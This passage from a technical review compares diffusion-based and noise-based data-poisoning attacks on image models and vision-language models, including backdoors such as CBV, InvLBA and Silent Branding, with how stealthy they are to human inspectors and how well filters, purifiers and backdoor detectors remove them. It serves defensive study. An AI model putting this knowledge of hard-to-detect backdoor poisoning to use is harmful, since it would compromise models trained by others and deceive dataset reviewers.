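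A high perturbation limit therefore helps the perturbation attacks in the comparison of success rates but hurts them in the comparison of appearance. Running only 300 iterations may lower their success rates, since that is less than a sixth of the number Xu and colleagues used for Shadowcast. The visible noise in the example pictures comes from one untuned setting, so it doesn't show how much noise these attacks need.

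The only evidence that CBV's images look more natural is those example pictures. Guo and colleagues don't say how they chose them, and they didn't ask viewers to judge the images without knowing which were poisoned. They report PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for CBV but not for the other attacks, so readers can't compare the attacks on those measures either.

### How far CBV's images are from their originals

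The reported PSNR can be turned into a typical error, meaning the root of the average squared change. On the scale from 0 to 255, it is

$$e=255\times10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}.$$

For CBV's usual settings, PSNR is 23.81 decibels and $e$ is about 16.4 levels. Both are computed over the whole picture, including the background that CBV leaves unchanged. If the mask covers a share $m$ of the picture and nothing outside it changes, all the squared error falls inside the mask, so the typical error there is $e/\sqrt{m}$.

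The reported SSIM of 0.704 gives a rough check on the size of the mask. Unchanged areas have an SSIM of 1, so if the mask covers a fraction $m$ of the image, the average SSIM inside it would have to be about $1-(1-0.704)/m$. This estimate ignores the small comparison windows that straddle the edge of the mask.

| Share of the picture inside the mask | Typical error inside the mask (levels out of 255) | SSIM needed inside the mask |
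|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 33 | −0.18 |
| One third | 28 | 0.11 |
| One half | 23 | 0.41 |
| All of it | 16 | 0.70 |

If the mask covered a quarter of the picture, the typical error inside it would be 33 levels and the SSIM there would be slightly negative, so the redrawn area would share no structure with the original. That is unlikely for a dog that keeps its outline, so the average mask was probably larger, unless resizing or compression also changed the background. If the mask covered half the picture, the error inside it would be about 23 levels, still well above the usual limits for noise.

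*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) reports SSIM values of 0.86, 0.79 and 0.60 for an ordinary noise attack with noise limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. CBV's SSIM falls between the values for 8/255 and 16/255. This comparison is approximate because the noise attack's images came from a different dataset and fooled models that were already trained.

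Images with these figures could still look natural, but Guo and colleagues also describe the changes as imperceptible, which their measurements don't support. With typical errors of 20 or 30 levels across the main subject, a viewer comparing the image with the original would probably notice a difference.

### The quality figures for DiffUE

Meerza and colleagues report quality scores for both DiffUE, which shifts an image's semantic code to make it unlearnable, and three methods that add noise to pixels: EM, the original unlearnable-example method; REM, a version designed to survive adversarial training; and SEM, designed to survive random changes to the noise. The table lists their PSNR results on ImageNet. Its last column shows separate measurements from *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024), which also used 100 ImageNet classes and a limit of 8/255.

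| Method | Stated largest change (levels) | PSNR in the DiffUE paper | Typical error this implies (levels) | PSNR measured separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 8 | 29.1 | 9.0 | 34.2 |
| REM | 8 | 23.3 | 17.4 | 34.0 |
| SEM | 8 | 29.0 | 9.0 | not measured |
| DiffUE | 4 | 32.9 | 5.8 | not measured |

The typical error can't be greater than the largest change, so the PSNR must be at least 30.1 decibels for a limit of 8/255 and 36.1 for 4/255. All four PSNRs are lower than that, so they conflict with the stated limits.

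The small discrepancies for EM and SEM could come from resizing or compressing the images before measuring them. Only REM and SEM use a second layer of noise, here up to 4/255, while computing the protection. If the saved images accidentally included this layer, the total change could reach 12/255 and the floor would drop to 26.5 decibels. That would explain SEM's score, but REM's would still be more than 3 decibels too low.

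REM's result is therefore probably wrong, or comes from images that exceeded the limit. The separate measurement is nearly 11 decibels higher, so the typical error was less than a third as large. REM's SSIM of 0.389 in the DiffUE paper is also suspiciously low, well below the 0.60 reported for ordinary noise at twice the limit.

DiffUE's score has a different explanation, since its 4/255 is an estimate and not a cap on the finished images. The autoencoder also adds error because it doesn't reconstruct images exactly, even from unaltered latent codes.

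That error depends on the number of decoding steps. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (2021), which introduced the type of model that DiffUE uses, reports results for unaltered faces from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. With 10 steps, the average squared error was 0.001 and SSIM was 0.827. With 100 steps, the error fell to 0.0000607 and SSIM rose to 0.991. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these errors correspond to PSNRs of about 30 and 42 decibels.

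DiffUE's protected portraits from the same collection have a PSNR of 32.4 and an SSIM of 0.814. Reconstruction alone could account for nearly all of the difference from the originals with 10 decoding steps, but would account for only about a tenth of the squared error with 100. Meerza and colleagues don't give the number of steps. They could show how much of the difference comes from reconstruction by encoding and decoding the photographs with no protective shift and reporting the PSNR.

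These problems undermine DiffUE's apparent advantage in PSNR. If EM, REM and SEM had used the 4/255 limit that Meerza and colleagues quote for DiffUE, none could have scored below 36.1 decibels. Even at 8/255, the separate scores for EM and REM are higher than DiffUE's. DiffUE may still look better, since PSNR doesn't depend on where errors fall in an image. DiffUE also scored about twice as well on FID, which compares the features of two sets of images, but that comparison used the same doubtful rival images. In their user study, Meerza and colleagues limited the rivals to 4/255 instead of 8/255, so the viewers' ratings don't apply to the images in the quality table.

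### Designing a fair test

A fair test would compare how the images look when both attacks succeed equally often. For example, the goal might be to make a vision-language model label people as dogs in 60% of triggered images. Researchers would give the noise attack and the diffusion attack the same surrogate, trigger, captions and number of poisoned images. They would then tune each attack separately to reach 60% with the least visible change.

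Tuning the noise attack would mean trying limits such as 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, each with enough iterations for the objective to stop improving. Tuning the diffusion attack would mean varying the guidance strength, the mask size and the initial amount of noise. Each setting would need several training runs because success varies between runs. If one method couldn't reach 60% at any setting, that would itself be a useful result. The researchers would also run a clean model on the triggered pictures to see how often it mentions dogs anyway.

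Two extra sets of images would show what viewers are reacting to. The first would be photographs with noise added only inside CBV's mask, so that both methods leave the background unchanged and the diffusion model gains no advantage from it. The second would be photographs that the diffusion model has redrawn without poisoning guidance. If viewers notice these as often as the poisoned images, they are noticing the redrawing rather than the poison.

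Human viewers are essential because automatic scores are a poor substitute. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 measures with human ratings of altered images. Even the most consistent measure's correlation with the ratings seldom exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Fazlija and colleagues' method for collecting ratings would also suit poisoned images. About 50 people judge each attack. Each person sees 50 real and 50 altered pictures, randomly selected and shown one at a time, and rates each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants must first pass a colour-vision test and show that they understand the task, and checks during the study identify people who aren't paying attention. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost at about £215 per attack.

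The usual statistical test looks for a difference between two groups, and with too few viewers it can easily miss one. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that an attack is invisible. Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test instead, which requires the attack's designer to show that

$$-0.2\le\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}\le0.2,$$

where $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{altered}}$ are the average ratings of the two groups. They based the margin of 0.2 on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between their own experiments.

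For poisoned training images, viewers should also judge separately whether the caption fits, so that wrong captions don't count as visible alterations. The researchers should choose the pictures at random and include enough plain skies and walls to show how noise looks where it is hardest to hide.

A second group of viewers should see each poisoned image beside its original, in random order, and say which one has been altered. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Viewers might struggle to identify the images altered with noise at a low limit but easily identify CBV's, even if CBV does better when viewers see one image at a time. CBV's images would then look natural, but their changes would be noticeable beside the originals, and a defender who could find the original photographs online could catch them.

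## Checking images by eye: what the human studies measured

In different studies, researchers asked people what a poisoned image shows, which image is poisoned, how natural an image looks, or whether it belongs in a training set. An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. The table compares the main results with the scores expected from guessing, clean images or a cruder attack. It omits CBV because Guo and colleagues ran no blind study.

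| Study | Viewers | Question | For comparison | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souri and colleagues, generated base images | Annotators | Which of ten classes does it show? | Guessing: 10% right. Real photographs: 93% right | 96.8% right |
| Xiang and colleagues, InvLBA | 20 people | Which of these five images is poisoned? | Guessing: 20% right | 19.8% right |
| Zeng and colleagues, five clean-label attacks | 15 professional inspectors | Is it clean, and does it match its label? | 9.13% of clean images flagged | Under 14% flagged |
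| Zeng and colleagues, wrong labels only | 3 professional inspectors | The same | The same | 91.67% flagged |
| Zeng and colleagues, ten attacks on both label and image | 30 professional inspectors | The same | The same | 89.2% flagged |
| Meerza and colleagues, DiffUE | 56 photographers, artists and content creators | How visible are the artefacts, from 1 to 5? | Clean images: 1.10. Added noise: 3.31 to 4.23 | 1.22 |
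| Jang and colleagues, Silent Branding | People and GPT-4o | Would you accept it for training? | Crudely pasted logos: easily spotted | Few marked as manipulated |

### Does the label fit?

Souri and colleagues mixed 500 of their generated images with 500 real CIFAR-10 photographs, with 50 per class in each group. They asked annotators to sort the images into the ten classes but didn't tell them which ones a diffusion model had made.

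The result supports the claim that the labels are accurate. It doesn't show that the images look untouched, because nobody asked the annotators about that. They also saw the images before the attacker's second stage, which adds noise of up to 16/255. Noise of that size seldom stops people from recognising a dog, so the labels are probably accurate for the finished poison too, but this study didn't test whether viewers would notice the noise.

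Annotators did slightly better on the generated images than on the real ones. If they judged each image once, they got 484 generated images and 465 real ones right, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The likely reason is that the classifier guiding the generator pushes each picture towards a clear example of its class. Real collections include awkward photographs that people misread. A reviewer who checks only labels might therefore approve this kind of poison more often than genuine data.

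### Can viewers find the poison?

Xiang and colleagues briefed 20 people on what backdoor triggers usually look like, then showed them groups of five images, one poisoned and four clean, and asked them to pick the poisoned one. There were 200 groups for each of three datasets. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, and the viewers were wrong 80.78% of the time on the CIFAR-10 sample, 80.43% on the ImageNet sample and 79.45% on the car pictures.

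This is better evidence than most claims of invisibility have. Viewers had to choose an image every time, so the result doesn't depend on how suspicious they were. The number of judgements also seems large, because all three percentages match a whole number of mistakes out of 4,000, the total if each of the 20 people judged all 200 groups. With 4,000 independent choices, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points either way. Choices made by the same person aren't fully independent, so the true margin is wider, but the study would almost certainly have shown it if viewers could find the poison 30% of the time.

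It is unclear from the description of the test whether the four clean images were real photographs or generated ones. These augmented datasets contain four generated images for every real one, and Xiang and colleagues point out that the flaws in generated images make triggers harder to identify. If the clean images were also generated, the test shows that viewers can't pick out the image made from the altered latent code among other generated images. They might still notice it among real photographs.

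The test also didn't include any images poisoned with added noise, so it can't show that InvLBA is harder to see than the older attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested some of those older attacks, but with a different task. Their 48 inspectors came from three data-labelling companies. Each inspector checked one set of 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 100 of which were poisoned, and three inspectors checked each set. None of the 16 attacks in their study used a diffusion model to make the poisoned images.

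The five clean-label attacks were the hidden-trigger attack, an older attack called Label-Consistent, and three versions of Narcissus. One version of Narcissus was the ordinary one, with noise of up to 16/255, one was confined to the shape of a watermark, and one was smooth, without abrupt changes between pixels. On average, inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned images from these five attacks.

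Zeng and colleagues compare this with 90%, the share of poisoned images that someone would miss by flagging a tenth of all images at random. The inspectors also flagged 9.13% of clean images, so they were only slightly more likely to flag a clean-label poisoned image than a clean one. If that rate held for these five attacks, an inspector would discard about 96 images from a set of 1,000, at most 14 of them poisoned. The share of poison in the remaining images would fall from 10% to about 9.5%.

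Inspectors did far better when the label was wrong, and a visible mark on the picture seems to have added little. They caught slightly less of the poison when an attack changed both labels and images than when it changed only labels, even though some of the attacks that changed both stamped a patch or watermark on the picture. Different inspectors judged the different attacks, so this small gap means little. But if they had been looking hard for tampering, they should have caught clearly more of the images that were both altered and mislabelled.

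On CIFAR-10, people missed most of both the noise poison and InvLBA's diffusion poison. Studies on such small images can't show that one method looks more natural than the other. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 pixels, about a fiftieth of the pixels in an ImageNet picture at the usual training size of 224 by 224. Even a clean photograph looks blocky when enlarged enough to see, and it has little smooth sky where speckle could stand out. Zeng and colleagues name image resolution as a question for further work. InvLBA's results on the larger ImageNet and car pictures are more informative.

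### Does it look natural?

Meerza and colleagues tested larger pictures on people whose job or hobby involves looking at images. They recruited 26 photographers, 13 digital artists and 17 social media creators through photography, digital art and content-creation forums. Each participant used their own device to view 20 sets of portraits and landscapes, including three sets of their own portraits. Each set contained five versions of one picture: the clean original, a DiffUE version and three versions with added noise limited to 4/255.

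| Version | Naturalness (5 is best) | Visible artefacts (1 is best) | Judged usable | Average rank among the four altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.90 | 1.10 | 98.5% | not ranked |
| DiffUE | 4.65 | 1.22 | 98.5% | 1.22 |
| SEM | 3.11 | 3.31 | 61.5% | 2.13 |
| EM | 3.76 | 3.97 | 56.5% | 2.86 |
| REM | 2.91 | 4.23 | 19.2% | 3.79 |

These viewers objected strongly to noise at 4/255, whereas professional inspectors missed most of the clean-label poison on CIFAR-10, which included noise at 16/255. Some of the difference must come from the conditions, since these viewers saw larger pictures and could compare five versions of each one. The noise may also have been stronger than stated. The quality scores that Meerza and colleagues report elsewhere for EM, REM and SEM conflict with the stated limits, and if the same fault affected the images in the user study, viewers saw noise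 above 4/255. Measuring the PSNR of those images would show whether they did.

The study was fairly demanding for DiffUE in some ways because it used a semantic shift of up to 0.35 for every picture, while the portraits used for DiffUE's quality scores had a limit of 0.25. Viewers could also compare DiffUE's version with the clean one. However, each set included three visibly noisy versions, which could have made DiffUE look better by contrast.

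DiffUE's naturalness score was only 0.25 points below that of the clean images. Fazlija and colleagues, who also use a five-point scale, apply an equivalence test in which the average ratings of real and altered images may differ by no more than 0.2. DiffUE would narrowly fail by that standard, although the two studies worded their questions differently. Meerza and colleagues give a range of about 0.1 either side of each score without explaining what it measures. With 56 viewers, the results are enough to show that the gap is real if the range is the usual spread between viewers, but the gap could be due to chance if the range is the uncertainty in the average.

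Viewers found DiffUE's pictures usable exactly as often as clean ones. This is probably the most important result for a photographer who wants to protect pictures before posting them. Someone checking a dataset needs to know whether people can tell that a picture has been altered, which this result doesn't show, because a usable picture can still look slightly different from a clean one.

### Would a reviewer reject it?

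Jang and colleagues came closest to imitating a real review. They asked participants to imagine they were preparing training data and warned them an attacker might have manipulated some of the images. Each participant saw 25 poisoned images, all containing the same logo, mixed with 25 originals. The images appeared one at a time with their text prompts. Participants accepted or rejected each image and gave a reason for every rejection, such as manipulation, poor quality or a mismatch with the text.

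Jang and colleagues describe the detection rate for their poisoned images as low. For comparison, they pasted logos of a similar size at random places in other pictures, and participants spotted these easily. Using a diffusion model to fit the logo into the scene therefore made it harder to spot.

The study counted a rejection as a detection only when the participant's reason was manipulation. If a participant rejected a poisoned picture because the backpack looked badly drawn, the study counted it as a miss, even though the rejection would have kept the picture out of the training set. A strict reviewer might therefore remove more of the poison than the reported rates suggest, while also discarding some good pictures.

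Half of the pictures contained the same logo, but the repetition evidently didn't alert most participants. People did much better when they knew what to look for. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues showed viewers the logo, then asked whether it appeared in pictures produced by a poisoned model. Detection software had already found the logo in all of these pictures, and viewers agreed with the software 85% of the time. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the logo may be easier or harder to see in the model's outputs than in the training images.

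GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, was given the same accept-or-reject test. It rejected slightly more of the poisoned images than people did, but it also rejected nearly as many of the untouched originals, so its rejections did little to distinguish the two. It did better when Jang and colleagues showed it several images at once and asked about them as a set. It could then detect the repeated logo, and once it had, it continued to find the logo in later images. They give examples of this but no overall detection rate. Newer models may well do better on single images too.

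*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack on the stage of training in which an image generator learns what people prefer from their choices between pairs of pictures. The attacker adds noise of up to 8/255 to a good generated picture and submits it beside a deliberately worse one. Duan and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the image encoder used in that training and computes the noise directly on it, without a surrogate. The attack needs annotators to prefer the better picture, which is their ordinary job, and they never have to decide whether an image is suspicious. Faint speckle makes little difference to their choice because the other picture is plainly worse.

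Duan and colleagues also ran a blind study with human viewers. Their poison is pixel noise, so the study measured how visible that noise is on generated pictures. It can't show whether steering a diffusion model produces more natural poison. Some developers use a vision-language model instead of a person to choose between the pictures, and Duan and colleagues didn't test whether such a model would pick the poisoned one.

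### Inspecting a real dataset

Nearly all of these results come from people testing their own method, who chose the pictures, the settings and the wording of the question. The study by Zeng and colleagues is only a partial exception, because several of them had designed Narcissus and their paper proposes software to replace human inspection, so they also had an interest in showing that inspectors miss poison. That interest doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent group has more reason to look for conditions in which viewers spot the poison.

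The tests also contained far more poison than most real datasets would. Poisoned images made up 10% of the images shown to the professional inspectors, 20% of those shown to InvLBA's viewers and 50% of those shown to Silent Branding's. If an inspector with the error rates that Zeng and colleagues measured for clean-label poison checked 100,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, the inspector would flag about 9,100 clean images and at most 14 poisoned ones. At most about one in 650 flagged images would be poisoned.

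Inspectors did well against wrong labels, but they may still miss too much poison to assemble the small set of known-clean images that many automatic defences need. Zeng and colleagues tested one detector that caught 99.95% of BadNets poison when it had 100 clean images to learn from, but only 3.11% when one of those 100 was poisoned. BadNets changes both the image and its label, and inspectors caught 89.2% of the poison on average in attacks of that kind. At that rate, about 1.3% of the images they approved would still be poisoned, and a random sample of 100 would include at least one poisoned image nearly three times in four.

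Most web-scale data is not inspected this closely. Souri and colleagues describe the usual collection process as automated, with little or no human oversight. Full inspection is impractical because one person looking at each of the 400 million images in LAION-400M for one second would need nearly 13 years without a break. Checking a sample wouldn't help much either. If 0.01% of the images were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one or more of them.

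A person can realistically look at every image in the small datasets that people download to fine-tune a model. Attacks such as CBV and Silent Branding also need a high share of poison in these datasets. At one second per image, a person could look through 3,000 pictures in 50 minutes, and if 5% were poisoned, 150 would be altered. A reviewer who laid out the whole set in large grids would have a better chance of noticing a repeated logo than the participants who saw one picture at a time.

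## Detecting and cleaning poisoned data with software

Software can check every image in a dataset and pick up patterns that people miss. A defender would usually start with the pixels, then look for images with unusual features, then filter or redraw all the images, and finally test the trained model for a backdoor. Most published tests of these methods use images poisoned with added noise. In the clearest test that treated both kinds of poison the same way, a filter removed nearly all the effect of added noise but left most of the effect of a diffusion model's changes.

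### Looking for noise in the pixels

Frequency analysis separates the slow changes in a picture, such as the shading of a sky, from the fast ones, such as the difference between one pixel and the next. In most photographs the slow changes are much stronger, and power falls roughly with the square of the frequency $f$. Noise behaves differently. If each pixel moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ independently of its neighbours, the noise has the same average power at every frequency, so

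$$\frac{\text{noise power}}{\text{photograph's power}}\;\propto\;\varepsilon^2 f^2 .$$

Doubling the frequency makes the noise about four times as prominent relative to the photograph, so a frequency detector looks for too much power at high frequencies. The checkerboard attack should be the easiest to catch, since its pattern has the highest frequency an image can hold. The smooth version of Narcissus should be much harder to catch.

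The detector also needs clean examples to set a threshold for excessive power, and Han and colleagues note that one poisoned image among 100 can ruin its performance.

Guided Diffusion Poisoning adds bounded noise to its generated pictures, so it should leave the high-frequency traces that pixel-noise detectors look for. CBV, InvLBA and DiffUE leave less of this noise because denoising or decoding tends to smooth it away. Meerza and colleagues describe DiffUE's changes as gentle shifts in lighting and tone, in contrast to the high-frequency "static" of pixel noise. The generator may also leave frequency traces, but those would show only that the picture was generated.

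### Looking for images with unusual features

A method called spectral signatures needs no clean images. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects the feature vector $f(x_i)$ of every image in a class. If the poisoned images share something that the clean ones lack, the features should vary strongly along one direction, $v$, with the poison towards one end. Each image gets the score

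$$s_i=\big\langle f(x_i)-\bar f,\;v\big\rangle^2,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average feature vector of the class. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains again.

Souri and colleagues tried this method and six others on Guided Diffusion Poisoning. The table gives the results for a backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images and noise of up to 16/255.

| Defence | What it does | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
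|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.71% | 92.15% |
| Spectral signatures | Removes images with outlying features | 16.21% | 90.13% |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images | 24.40% | 91.66% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Makes the model unlearn images with suspiciously low loss | 27.56% | 89.95% |
| DP-SGD | Adds noise to the training gradients | 27.65% | 91.47% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes | 29.89% | 82.52% |
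| STRIP | Rejects suspicious inputs at test time | 39.21% | 91.96% |
| Neural Cleanse | Tries to reconstruct the trigger | 47.71% | 92.15% |

None of the seven defences stops the attack completely, but Souri and colleagues' conclusion that it bypasses all of them is true only in that sense. Spectral signatures cut the attack's success rate by about two-thirds while lowering accuracy by two points. This left it weaker than an undefended Sleeper Agent attack with the same number of images (29.11%). Souri and colleagues set each defence to keep accuracy high, and they acknowledge that stricter settings can weaken poisoning much further but make the model less accurate.

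The evidence is weaker for attacks on a single picture. Spectral signatures and DP-SGD each cut the success rate from 70% to 50%, and mixup cut it to 40%. If these tests used ten pairings of picture and false class, as the main ones did, these drops amount to two or three pairings.

These tests can't show whether generated base images make poison harder to remove, because Souri and colleagues don't report how Witches' Brew or Sleeper Agent fared against the same defences at the same settings. The finished images also contain ordinary noise, and the defences may have acted mainly on that noise.

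### Using a few known poisons to find the rest

Someone investigating a suspicious dataset may already have confirmed a few poisoned images. SAGE, the defence that Han and colleagues propose, uses them to find others. It compares every remaining image $x$ with a small verified set and computes

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\cos(h(x),\,h(x_j))}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\cos(h(x),\,h(x_j))}} .$$

Here $h$ gives the features from a network trained on a separate image collection, $g_j$ is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a known clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches dominate. The result is a weighted vote between 0 and 1, and SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more. The verified set can be tiny because SAGE doesn't fit anything to it.

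Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 using 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisons. The attacks were gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, and two feature-matching attacks. In every test, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed between 769 and 995 images in all, less than 2% of the training set, and held attack success to 5% or less.

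It was less effective on Tiny-ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons, though this was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. It was also less effective against backdoor attacks. It cut Narcissus's success rate from 91.2% to 13.1%, but three attacks that pair a fixed trigger with carefully chosen training images still succeeded 27% to 46% of the time.

Results for the other methods in the comparison depended heavily on the attack. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group of features in each class, cut the success rate of Narcissus to 4.3% but left that of a patch-based backdoor at 89.2%. FLARE, which uses features from every layer, suppressed all four backdoors, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to between 46% and 55%.

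A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a defence found the poison. Against gradient matching at 16/255, SAGE and another defence, EPIC, both reduced success to 5%. SAGE discarded about 900 images, 480 of them poisoned, while EPIC discarded about 20,000, of which only 60 were poisoned. The success rate in a defence paper is therefore best read alongside the number of clean images lost.

When Han and colleagues tested SAGE against gradient matching on models trained from scratch, accuracy fell by about five points after SAGE removed under 2% of the images, and by about the same amount after another method removed less than 0.5%. Removing so few images shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so the defended and undefended models may have had different training settings.

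The main practical difficulty with SAGE is finding the two known poisoned images it requires. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a forensic expert who never makes a mistake would have to examine about 200 images to find two. At 0.1%, the expert would have to examine about 2,000. The verified clean images should also come evenly from all the classes. When Han and colleagues picked them without regard to class, SAGE discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. They didn't test SAGE on poisoned images made with diffusion models.

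### Filtering every image

In purification, the defender passes every image through a filter or generative model and trains on the results, without first searching for poisoned images. JPEG compression is the simplest choice. It can weaken added noise because it coarsely stores or discards fine detail, where the noise is most prominent.

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, use a network that can describe an image only with a fixed set of stored patterns. It shrinks a 32-by-32 image to an 8-by-8 grid of feature vectors and replaces each vector $z$ with the nearest of 512 stored vectors, called a codebook:

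$$z\;\rightarrow\;\arg\min_{e_k\in\{e_1,\dots,e_{512}\}}\|z-e_k\|_2 .$$

A decoder then redraws the picture from the stored vectors. A small change to the pixels often doesn't change which stored vector is nearest, and then the decoder draws the same thing with or without the noise. Choosing one of the 512 vectors takes 9 bits, so the whole grid holds 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the original pixels. A second network, trained to tell redrawn images from real ones, keeps the results sharp.

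The table compares this method with JPEG and the diffusion version of PureGen, an earlier purifier. Each attack poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope arranges poisoned images around the attacker's target in feature space. Each cell lists the attack's success rate, then the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.00% / 94.84% | 43.95% / 94.89% | 46.00% / 89.84% |
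| JPEG | 0% / 90.00% | 1.78% / 92.94% | 0% / 90.40% |
| PureGen, diffusion version | 0% / 90.93% | 1.64% / 90.99% | 0% / 91.53% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% / 92.80% | 1.64% / 94.61% | 0% / 91.43% |

PureVQ-GAN, PureGen and JPEG compression all nearly eliminated the attacks. PureVQ-GAN gave one to three points more accuracy than JPEG. Its main advantage over PureGen is speed, since it needs one pass per image instead of hundreds of steps. Branch and colleagues report that it is more than 50 times faster. A defender with little time or money could start with JPEG.

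They report an average PSNR above 40 decibels for purified images, which is hard to believe. That score means a typical error of less than 2.6 levels out of 255, and a 576-bit description would seldom be enough to redraw a photograph that accurately. If they measured PSNR against the poisoned image instead of the clean one, the score would mean that noise of 8 or 16 levels had survived almost intact. The low attack success rates suggest that it didn't, so the PSNR figure is probably wrong.

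Branch and colleagues tested only added noise. Their results don't show that the same filters would stop CBV or InvLBA.

### The same filters on added noise and on DiffUE

Meerza and colleagues applied the same filters to four protected versions of CIFAR-10. EM, REM and SEM add noise to the pixels, whereas DiffUE shifts a semantic code. High accuracy on clean test images means the filter defeated the protection.

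| Training images | No filter | Gaussian blur | JPEG | Greyscale | Diffusion purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 95.64% | 91.26% | not reported | 91.65% | 91.17% |
| EM | 11.98% | 32.71% | 45.22% | 83.23% | 90.33% |
| REM | 13.22% | 28.53% | 38.12% | 63.87% | 89.57% |
| SEM | 18.92% | 24.22% | 32.92% | 34.23% | 89.29% |
| DiffUE | 10.79% | 12.43% | 17.22% | 13.99% | 33.97% |

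Diffusion purification restored 97% to 99% of the accuracy lost to the noise methods and about 29% of the accuracy lost to DiffUE, with unprotected images put through the same purifier as the baseline. DiffUE held up better even though its stated perturbation limit was half that of the noise methods, but its finished images can exceed that limit.

The same pattern appeared when Meerza and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds worst-case noise to the images during training so that the model learns to ignore small pixel changes. With training noise of 4/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 76.95% for EM, 64.64% for REM and 46.85% for SEM, but only to 17.11% for DiffUE. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 17.20% for DiffUE and 70.23% for unprotected images.

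JPEG compression stopped gradient matching completely in the PureVQ-GAN comparison, but here it raised accuracy under EM only to 45.22%, so a filter's results against one kind of noise attack don't reliably predict its results against another. Gradient matching alters only 1% of the images and depends on a precise alignment that a small disturbance can spoil. EM adds an easy shortcut for the model to every image, so even a weakened pattern can still dominate training.

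### Why altered content survives

A small blur shows the difference. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. In a checkerboard that raises or lowers each pixel by $\varepsilon$, every block contains five pixels moved one way and four moved the other, so the average change is

$$\frac{5\varepsilon-4\varepsilon}{9}=\frac{\varepsilon}{9}.$$

If a filter averages nine pixels that have each moved up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the average typically changes by only $\varepsilon/3$. But if the attacker makes a whole cheek slightly brighter, all nine pixels move the same way and their average still changes by $\varepsilon$. The filter can't remove that change without also removing the real shading of the face.

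Diffusion purification is cleverer but has a similar limit. The purifier mixes random noise into the image and then denoises it. Write the poisoned image as $x_b+\delta$, where $x_b$ is the original and $\delta$ is now any change, whatever its size or shape. After mixing, the image is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_b+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n .$$

A diffusion purifier first adds noise to the image, which shrinks every kind of change by the same factor, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. It then denoises the image towards something that could be a real photograph, which removes speckle but keeps a smile, warmer light or slightly different fur. The changes made by DiffUE and CBV are already likely under a similar model. To remove them, the purifier would have to add so much noise that it would also lose the original lighting and fur.

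Purification still weakens DiffUE somewhat, raising accuracy from 10.79% to 33.97%. Part of DiffUE's effect probably lies in fine detail that the purifier redraws.

Xiang and colleagues tested InvLBA with a different diffusion purifier, DataElixir. Backdoor success fell from 98.27% to 78.28% on their small sample of CIFAR-10, from 72.44% to 51.20% on ten ImageNet classes, and from 97.56% to 81.50% on celebrity faces. The attack kept between 71% and 84% of its original success rate. By contrast, PureGen cut Narcissus's success rate from 43.95% to 1.64%. This difference fits the idea that changes made in a generator's latent code are harder to remove.

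But that comparison mixes different purifiers, datasets and poisoning rates. Xiang and colleagues didn't test DataElixir against a noise attack, and they don't report the purified models' accuracy on ordinary images. If InvLBA's trigger also fools models trained on clean data, some of the 78.28% would remain even with a perfectly cleaned training set.

### Testing the trained model

A defender who can't find or remove the poison can still look for a backdoor after training. STRIP checks the inputs that a model receives in use. It alters each input many times, for example by blending other pictures into it, and records the probabilities $p_c$ that the model gives to each answer $c$. It then computes their entropy,

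$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c .$$

When an ordinary image is altered repeatedly, the model's answers vary and their entropy is high, but a strong trigger forces the same answer each time and keeps the entropy low.

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign other pictures to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues treat a model as backdoored when its anomaly index, which measures how far the most suspicious class stands out, exceeds 2. Models poisoned with InvLBA stayed below 2 on all three datasets they checked.

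Pruning tries to remove the backdoor by removing neurons. TIJO is more like Neural Cleanse, but it tries to reconstruct the image and text parts of a trigger together, which suits vision-language models.

Guo and colleagues tested CBV against four defences. TIJO detected about 30% of the backdoors. Removing up to 10% of the neurons didn't weaken the attack, though the model began to do worse on ordinary pictures. STRIP found similar entropy in clean and poisoned samples, and Neural Cleanse gave both a low anomaly index. Guo and colleagues conclude that CBV defeats these defences, partly because its poison looks natural.

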